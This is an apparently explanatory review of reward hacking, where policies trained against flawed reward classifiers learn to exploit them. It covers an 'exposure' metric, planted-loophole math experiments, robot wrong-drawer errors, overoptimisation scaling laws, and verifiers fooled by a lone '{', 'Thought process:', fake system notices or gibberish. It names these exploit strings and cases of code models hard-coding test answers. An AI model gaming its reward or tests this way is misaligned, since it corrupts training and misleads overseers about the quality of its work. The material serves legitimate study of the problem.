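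But some false positives are harmless, and some errors even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training in a simplified setting with a single request and exact gradients. An output's own effect on its chances is proportional to its current probability times its advantage. An output that scores below the starting policy's average therefore tends to become less likely, even if the classifier overrates it. In the running example the average is 0.11, so raising a worthless article's score from 0 to 0.05 would generally do no harm.

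They also show that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs make little difference for a while. Let q be the starting probability of all the misjudged outputs together, Δ the largest error in their rewards, and B the length of the longest vector of features that the policy uses to describe an output. Training on the flawed reward keeps the policy within a distance ε of the one that the true reward would produce, up to time T, if

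$$q \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad T \le \frac{1}{10B^2}\,\log\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, q}$$

The length of the guaranteed period depends on the logarithm of how rare the misjudged outputs are, and rarity entered the optimum under a KL penalty in the same way. Making those outputs a thousand times rarer therefore extends the period by a fixed amount, (log 1,000)/(10B²), rather than multiplying it by a thousand.

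The errors that help training involve mediocre outputs. If these are more common than excellent ones at the start, a policy trained on the true reward can concentrate on them and stall for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly scoring them low can steer the policy past them. Standard accuracy treats this error and a loophole as equally bad. When Shang and colleagues weighted errors by their likely harm, their measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

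### From classifier error to lost quality

Regret is the gap in true quality between a good policy that one might have had and the policy that one actually gets. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a small average error doesn't guarantee a small regret. They consider methods that sample outputs from a starting policy, score them with a reward model and return one. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs. Coverage, C, is the average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over the outputs of π\*, the good policy used for comparison. It is large when the good policy's outputs are rare under the starting policy. For any such method, and any C of at least 16 that the starting policy allows, there is a true reward and a reward model with error at most ε² for which

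$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and C = 10,000, the regret can be at least 0.25 even when the typical error is only 0.01.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that such a reward model exists, but not whether training on real labels tends to produce one. Success is still possible when coverage is good, because Huang and colleagues give a method whose regret is at most a constant times the same square root. Best-of-n does less well in general. Their bound for it has one term that shrinks as n grows and another that grows as √(nε²), the same trade-off as in the running example. With the best choice of n, the guarantee scales as ε^(2/3), so making the error a thousand times smaller improves the guarantee only a hundredfold. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that only compare pairs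 of outputs, where the worst-case loss grows in proportion to error times coverage.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to judging reward models for best-of-n by their squared error, because doubling every score can change that error but leaves best-of-n's choices the same. It finds that best-of-n is optimal when error is measured by how far the model's pairwise win rates are from the true ones. It also proposes a modified method to reduce reward hacking, so it doesn't treat ordinary best-of-n as immune.

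In one experiment, a reward model's accuracy only partly predicted the results of optimising against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten language reward models on data with different shares of the labels randomly reversed. They treated each model in turn as the gold label and optimised against the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation with true performance of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, but models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Random reversals probably produce fewer systematic errors than real labelling does, so accuracy may be less informative outside this experiment.

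How well the reward model's accuracy predicted performance also depended on the test examples. Under best-of-n, performance on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics requests, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of request. Testing on answers from the model about to be optimised didn't consistently improve the prediction. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative when the test pairs matched a high-ranked answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger optimisation moves the policy towards high-ranked answers, where agreement between the reward model and the gold label matters most.

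## Which of the classifier's errors will the policy find?

A classifier may have many loopholes, and a training run may exploit only one or two. Testing the classifier alone shows which bad outputs it would accept, but not which of them the policy will produce. Two studies from 2026 combine such tests with samples of the starting policy's outputs to predict, before training, which errors will spread. One trains a language model on mathematics problems, and the other trains robots on video of their own attempts.

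### Exposure

A loophole's propensity p is how often the policy produces that kind of output before training. Lyu and colleagues multiply it by the false-positive rate f and by the number N of outputs sampled per training step, and call the result the exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded outputs per step at the start of training. Their runs sampled 256 outputs a step. If the policy produces a pattern 1% of the time and the classifier accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.90, or 2.3. A pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the classifier accepts 13% of the time has an exposure of only 1.3, although it is four times as common. In the running example, the policy produces loophole articles 0.1% of the time (p = 0.001) and the classifier always accepts them (f = 1), so their exposure at 256 articles a step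 would be 0.26.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that the pattern with the highest exposure would spread first. They reasoned that a behaviour takes hold once the policy has received a roughly fixed number of rewards for it, so the pattern rewarded at the fastest rate should reach that number first.

### An experiment with planted loopholes

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each reward classifier was another language model that accepted or rejected the policy's answer after comparing it with a reference answer. This verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A rule-based checker supplied the gold label but had no influence on training.

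Earlier work found 14 patterns that fool such classifiers. They include a lone "{", the word "True", the opening "Thought process:" with nothing after it, a fake system notice, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues tested a typical example of each on seven classifiers, using 471 problems. False-positive rates ranged from almost zero to about 90%.

Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the policy matched any of these patterns, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with pattern strings. They rotated the patterns' shares across three starting policies, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. The same classifier could then be tested on the same pattern at three different propensities, which separates the effect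 of propensity from that of the false-positive rate.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four classifiers, two problem sets (one hard, one easy) and the three starting policies. Nine more tested three further classifiers on the hard problems, and three controls started from policies with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and passed the classifier had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

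### Which pattern spread first

The policy exploited the classifier's errors in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two. In five of the 12 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Planting 14 patterns at once is artificial, because together they replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure had the lower value on one of exposure's two factors. In one run, the policy claimed authority for its answer 2.1% of the time, and the classifier wrongly accepted 61% of those answers. The policy gave explanations that contained no working 0.6% of the time, and the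 classifier wrongly accepted 90% of them. The claims of authority had the higher exposure (3.33 against 1.35) and spread first, even though the classifier accepted the empty explanations at a higher rate.

In another four runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a patch would. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would spread first in three of the four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally spread first, exploitation began with a different pattern, only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

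| Patterns ranked by | Correct in 12 main runs with exploitation | Correct in 6 runs with two planted patterns | Correct in 4 runs with one pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Exposure also roughly predicted when a pattern would spread. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread, and the step at which the first pattern spread was close to inversely proportional to its exposure. The fitted curve gives about step 119 for an exposure of 2.3 and step 58 for 4.6. By the time the first pattern spread, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it, so the "fixed number" is only approximate. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation came within the forecast windows, but at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

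The false-positive rate alone was a good predictor of whether a pattern would spread at all. AUROC measures this as the chance that a score ranks a random pattern that spread above a random one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing. Across the 24 runs with the first four classifiers, AUROC was 0.937 for the false-positive rate, 0.847 for propensity and 0.974 for exposure. Exposure had a larger advantage in predicting which pattern would spread first.

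### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on the hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The classifiers accepted the patterns at the same average rate, 14.7%, on both the hard and the easy problems.

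GRPO, the training method, explains much of the difference. Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction q of a group of eight answers, giving each accepted answer a reward of 1 and each rejected one a reward of 0. The mean reward is q. Dividing by the standard deviation, with the usual sample correction of 8/7 in the variance, gives an accepted answer the advantage

$$A_{+} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

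The sample correction makes this advantage slightly smaller than those calculated earlier for the running example. When one answer in eight is accepted, its advantage is 2.47 instead of 2.65. Early in training, the classifiers that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

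Rejected exploits count too. A rejected answer gets the advantage −√(7q/(8(1 − q))). If the classifier accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is

$$f A_{+} + (1-f) A_{-} = \sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\;\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

So a pattern gains on average only if the classifier accepts it more often than it accepts the other answers in the group. For a pattern with f = 0.61, the average advantage is 0.92 where the classifier accepts 21% of answers and −0.06 where it accepts 64%. In the second setting, training would slowly remove the pattern because honest attempts receive higher rewards on average. A pattern with f = 0.90 gains in both settings, but its average advantage falls from 1.58 to 0.51.

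Multiplying this average advantage by propensity gives a more refined score than exposure. It raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking the patterns on easy problems lower, though Lyu and colleagues treat this as a secondary analysis. The refined score also helps explain why exposure failed in one of the runs with a blocked pattern. The predicted pattern, a fake system notice, had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the classifier accepted 26% of all answers, so using the notice would give the policy almost no advantage. The refined score did not predict the winning pattern in that run either.

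Removing the division by the standard deviation, as some researchers propose, would leave most of the gap. An accepted exploit would still have an advantage of 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. Difficulty may not fully explain the gap, because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources.

### Why a different pattern can take over later

Exposure describes the starting policy, but the acceptance rate a pattern must exceed to gain rises once one pattern has spread. At first, it must exceed only the rate for ordinary attempts, which the classifier seldom accepts on hard problems. When most answers in a group show the winning pattern, q approaches that pattern's false-positive rate, and only a pattern that the classifier accepts even more often can gain.

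This happened in six of the runs. In one of them, claims of authority spread at step 50. Empty explanations began to spread at step 70 and had replaced the claims by step 300. The explanations had an exposure of only 0.89 before training, but the classifier accepted them 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the claims. In another run with the same two patterns, the explanations disappeared from the policy's answers before they could spread, and the claims of authority remained. The false-positive rate therefore helps predict later takeovers, provided that the policy still samples the pattern.

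### A more accurate classifier that policies exploited more

Two of the classifiers were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model, and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a version of it that researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version judged the policy's ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%.

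In runs on hard problems from the same three starting policies, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate classifier all three times and the less accurate one once. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had already found classifiers of this type that were both more accurate and more vulnerable. Three runs per classifier are few, but the mechanism is clear. The accuracy test used ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong, which almost never contained the exploited patterns. Fine-tuning could therefore make the classifier better on those answers and worse on a lone "{" without lowering its test score.

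### How much depends on the planting

The study's main limitation is that without planted patterns the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. In one such run, the policy produced five pattern answers in 76,800 samples. Even if a classifier had accepted all of these patterns, their combined natural exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that spread first. If the fitted curve held that far beyond the data, exploitation would begin after roughly 11,000 steps. This extrapolation shows why 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence about a much longer run.

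The results therefore concern what happens once a policy already produces a bad pattern fairly often. Fine-tuning data can make a policy do so, but the experiments planted strings at a chosen dose, which is not the same as a pattern arising naturally. The policy was also small, the patterns were known in advance, and the 12 main runs with exploitation came from only three starting policies. The direct test of whether a larger dose makes exploitation more likely gave a result in the expected direction, but it was not conclusive (p = 0.056).

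Experiments in other settings support a role for propensity but show that other factors matter too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language-model judge an artificial preference for features such as self-praise or particular words. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings. They suggest that the rewarded feature was too rare in the other two. Exploitation also tended to begin earlier when, at the start of training, good answers contained the feature more often than bad ones did. Answers with such a feature tend to earn reward for their quality as well as the bonus for the feature, so its propensity can rise before the policy exploits anything.

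*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examined 325 runs of a language model learning to write code, with program tests rather than a learned classifier as the reward. The model could cheat by writing its own test function or, in a separate setting, by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. Cheating did not necessarily become dominant sooner when the starting policy cheated more often. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem changed the timing even when the starting policy was the same.

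Some of this fits the exposure account. More attempts produce more rewarded exploits per step, and showing easy problems first concentrates the hard ones later in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the exploits. Deng and colleagues suggest the latter as a possible reason why their easy-first runs turned to cheating earlier than many others. But in the hard-coding setting, the cheating that came to dominate was initially much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests, possibly because the model can reuse hard-coding on any problem, whereas a wrong program that passes by luck is little help on the next one. The exposure account treats each pattern separately, so it leaves out how well a pattern transfers between problems.

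### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues test a different rule, which compares an error's average score with the scores of the outputs it displaces. Their main task is the middle-drawer experiment described earlier. The reward comes from Robometer, a vision-language model that takes the instruction and eight video frames of the attempt and outputs a probability of success. An attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer is still not open enough and the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further.

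The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised both rates by more than ten percentage points. When the reward was the simulator's own measure of task completion, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Each reward was used in five runs, and both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. Training against a second visual reward model, RoboReward-8B, raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

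An engineer who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement. Most of the starting policy's attempts failed without opening either drawer far enough to count, and training replaced these with successes and wrong-drawer failures. In a related set of five runs from another starting policy, 302 failures of this kind became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures.

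### What the accuracy figure hid

Robometer also looked accurate overall. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but 0.539, close to guessing, for separating them from wrong-drawer failures alone.

The overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, a share of 0.17, and the other 352 were mostly easy to recognise. The calculation is

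$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, its AUROC for separating those two groups would have been zero, but its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues traced the fault by scoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every score fell sharply, so Robometer was responding to the type of task. With an instruction to open the top drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It detected that the robot had opened a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. Subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one did not help, because the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.

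### Predicting from what an error displaces

When optimisation is weak, the exponential reweighting formula gives a simple approximation for how an outcome's share p changes:

$$\Delta p \;\approx\; \frac{p\,(\bar r_c - \bar r)}{\beta}$$

Here r̄_c is the average reward for that outcome and r̄ is the average over everything it competes with. On the drawer task, any kind of attempt can replace any other, so r̄ is the average over all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored about twice that average, so both should become more common.

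Applying this rule requires identifying which behavior an error would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube of nearly the same red stood beside it. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and the scores of decoy stacks should be compared with those of correct stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube the robot used.

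With the decoy in the favoured position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that decoy stacks would increase, and the share of decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the cubes, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and correct stacks 0.73. They predicted that the error would not grow, and it disappeared. Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts, which averaged 0.34 in this placement, would have led them to predict wrongly that the error would grow.

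They also predicted no growth for a third arrangement, in which the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. The near-red attempts alone suggested that the error would grow. But the policy chose a position in the same way for both colours, and Robometer scored the target's position higher when the colours were pooled. The decoy stacks disappeared here too. The result supports the rule, but it also shows that the forecast can depend heavily on knowing how the policy makes its choices.

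To use the method as an audit, people or a simulator label one batch of the starting policy's attempts by outcome, and the classifier scores the same attempts. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with the 5,040 in a single training run. The prediction matched the result in all nine of their full training studies. They made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards, including the one for the original drawer experiment.

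### A physical robot and a repair

The researchers then ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm without further training, with 120 trials for each reward and 120 for the starting policy. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training on the simulator's signal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the simulation. Robometer also gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures on the physical robot an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's trials, so the audit would have detected the problem on real video too.

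Their repair removes the part of the score that comes from moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the software restores the scene for each of the eight video frames, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the edited frames. A robot that wrongly opened the upper drawer now appears to have opened nothing. On the starting policy's attempts, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61.

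| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The repaired reward did about as well as the simulator's own signal, without outcome labels. On the stacking task, it removed decoy stacks in the arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had increased them, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not prevent the errors, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. Training on this rule reduced successes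 from 88 to 25 out of 512, because nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer.

The method depends on a simulator that can restore and edit the scene during training, and on knowing which objects the robot should leave alone. The physical trials show that policies trained this way can transfer to a real arm, but not how to apply the repair to real-world video. The repair also doesn't address Robometer's other possible errors, such as classifying a partly open drawer as open far enough.

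### How the two rules fit together

Exposure and the displacement rule are closely related when the reward is 0 or 1. A pattern's average reward is then its false-positive rate f, and the average reward of all outputs is the acceptance rate q. The approximate change under weak optimisation becomes p(f − q)/β. Lyu and colleagues' refined score instead divides p(f − q) by √(q(1 − q)), a factor that comes from GRPO's normalisation. Exposure leaves out q. It still ranks patterns well on hard problems, where q is small and the leading patterns have false-positive rates much higher than q, but it overstates the danger where honest attempts often succeed.

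Shapira and colleagues find the same relation in their analysis of sycophancy. They show that the change in a behaviour's share is proportional to both p(1 − p), where p is its share under the starting policy, and the gap in its exponentially weighted reward. If the starting policy almost never produces a behaviour, its share therefore changes little at first, however much the classifier overrates it.

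Exposure is the more useful measure when a classifier accepts several recognisable tricks and an engineer wants to predict which will spread first, and roughly when. It can't be used to predict whether another trick will later replace the first, because that depends on what the policy still samples after the first has spread. It is also hard to apply to graded scores, because an output can earn a partial reward without the classifier clearly accepting it.

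The displacement rule works with graded scores and can flag an error that the classifier ranks below good work. It predicts whether an error will become more or less common better than it predicts the size of the change. When Luo and colleagues matched the formula to the reward gain from Robometer training on the drawer task, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, but the measured rise over eight runs was 10.2. The rule doesn't predict when the change will happen, and it applies only to weak optimisation.

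Both methods require someone to define the kinds of error in advance, and both depend on the starting policy producing those errors in the sample. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, a pattern that never appeared in 4,000 samples could still have had a propensity of up to 0.075%, with 95% confidence. At 256 outputs a step, its exposure would be at most 0.19, well below the level at which any pattern spread first. At 2,560 outputs a step, the limit would be 1.9, about the lowest exposure at which exploitation began in the main runs, although nobody has tested whether that threshold holds for larger batches.

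## What happened when language and content systems were trained against fixed classifiers?

Lyu and colleagues had to plant loopholes before their policy exploited any. Other researchers trained language models against a fixed classifier without planting loopholes, and compared the classifier's scores with an independent judgement as optimisation continued.

### A larger model in place of people

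Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements in 2022. Tracking quality through a long run would have required far more human labels than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model while the gold model scored the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually larger because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and the difference in size imitates that gap.

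Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly with n. The gain in gold score, R, fitted one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first and β how quickly the benefit erodes. Both are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its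 value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope would be infinite there.

Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α stayed the same across sizes while β fell. The KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β can increase it substantially. For example, a 20% fall in β that raises α/β from 2 to 2.5 multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by 2.7.

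More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data raised the gold score substantially, while going over the same data four times didn't raise it. A larger policy started out better and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, engineers could choose a reward classifier by its held-out loss alone.

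### What later work confirmed and changed

According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the rise and fall also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The decline could begin before the policy had finished its first pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the data contain M comparisons, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given request, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the start. Its gain in true reward, Δ, then satisfies

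$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term in the minimum reflects how few answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request, and they provide no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of roughly 2pM normal draws, which improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ and 3 million allow 4.7σ, so ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by an eighth. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), letting the policy move further from its starting point no longer raises the ceiling.

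Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A straight line in log M explained 99.0%, so this comparison is stronger evidence that the benefit of data grows slowly than it is for the exact formula. The results from larger reward models supported the square root more clearly. All of these tests used answers selected or reweighted from a fixed policy, and it is still unknown whether a policy in training follows the same curve.

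In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories, and their results weigh against choosing a reward classifier by its test score. A 32-billion-parameter gold model had learned to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled pairs of stories to train two kinds of smaller judges. Direct judges give only a verdict, while reasoning judges write an analysis first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on held-out pairs more often than the direct judges did.

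During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the update made the winner more likely relative to the loser. In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate direct judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The 95% interval for the lead excluded zero in five of the eight settings. In a related test of successive versions of a single reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

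Policies trained on reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of the run, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for direct judges. Under a reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, a medium one at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of a run of about 460 steps. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of policy size, but they measured training progress by KL divergence rather than steps, so both results can be true.

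It is unclear how well these rankings reflect the quality of the stories. The gold model is itself a direct judge from the same model family as the other direct judges, so they may share preferences that no human reader has. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the best stories from each side, it chose those trained on direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories that a policy wrote at its peak under a direct judge began with the same line, a repetition that a judge cannot detect when it sees only two stories at a time.

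Larger judges still helped. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best direct judge was the largest, with 14 billion, but among reasoning judges the 8-billion model did slightly better than the 14-billion one. Optimising harder also helped over the range Raychev and colleagues tried. Weakening the restraint that keeps the policy near its starting point, from 0.1 to 0.002, raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. In those runs, too strong a restraint reduced quality more than the judge's errors did.

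### Model-based checkers for mathematics

In mathematics, the gold label is less open to dispute because each problem has a reference answer, but it can be hard to tell whether another answer matches it. A checker built from fixed rules may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found that over 99% of the answers such rules accept are correct, but that the rules reject about 14% of correct answers. These false negatives become more common as the policy improves and solves problems with more complicated answers.

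To recover these rewards, they had a language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, once with the rules alone and once with the rules plus rechecks by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the general reasoning model that Lyu and colleagues later used. Average accuracy on six sets of test problems rose from 39.8% before training to 55.1% with the rules alone and 58.3% with both. When GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, graded the same tests, the combination's lead narrowed from 3.2 points to 2.0.

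Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second checker to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 68% to 73%, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) rose from 49% to 62%. While training the policy, they regularly drew 1,000 problems and had GPT-4o independently judge the policy's answers. On ordinary answers, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human graders.

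The training reward and the independent reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward surged while the independent one did not, accuracy on the test problems fell, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long, meaningless text, which the checker accepted. Before this, the run had reached an average accuracy of 58.1%, almost as good as the run with the original checker, so comparing the two rewards and stopping when they diverged would have lost very little accuracy.

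They then tested a range of checkers on fake answers like those the policy had found, and on others they invented. The table gives average results for four of the checkers. Precision and recall again refer only to answers that the rules had rejected.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | Accepts claims that the answer is correct | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
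| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The last two checkers have the same precision, but one accepts nearly a fifth of the gibberish and the other accepts none. xVerify gives its verdict without any written reasoning, while the other three reason first. Huang and colleagues think misleading answers can disrupt this reasoning. Judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first also held up better in the story-writing experiments, but in both studies the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

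These rates don't fully explain which run failed. The original checker accepted more than a fifth of the gibberish, but the policy did not exploit that weakness. Fine-tuning halved the rate, yet gibberish was one of the two patterns the policy then exploited. A category's average can hide individual strings that are accepted much more often, and the policy needed only a few such strings. The lone "{" was one of them. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the original model accepted it far less often than the fine-tuned one did, probably too rarely for it to compete with honest answers.

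### Classifiers that score each step

Some reward classifiers, called process reward models, score each step of a solution as well as the final answer, which should give the policy more precise feedback about where it went wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model with these scores as its only reward. The problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students.

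The experiments used two classifiers, which turn the step scores into a reward in different ways. Skywork's classifier estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward is its estimate at the last step. Qwen's classifier looks for the first mistake, and the reward is the lowest score that any step receives.

| Reward classifier | Reward during training | Accuracy on the training problems |
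|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | never above 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7B | reached 1.0 within 100 steps | fell to 0% |

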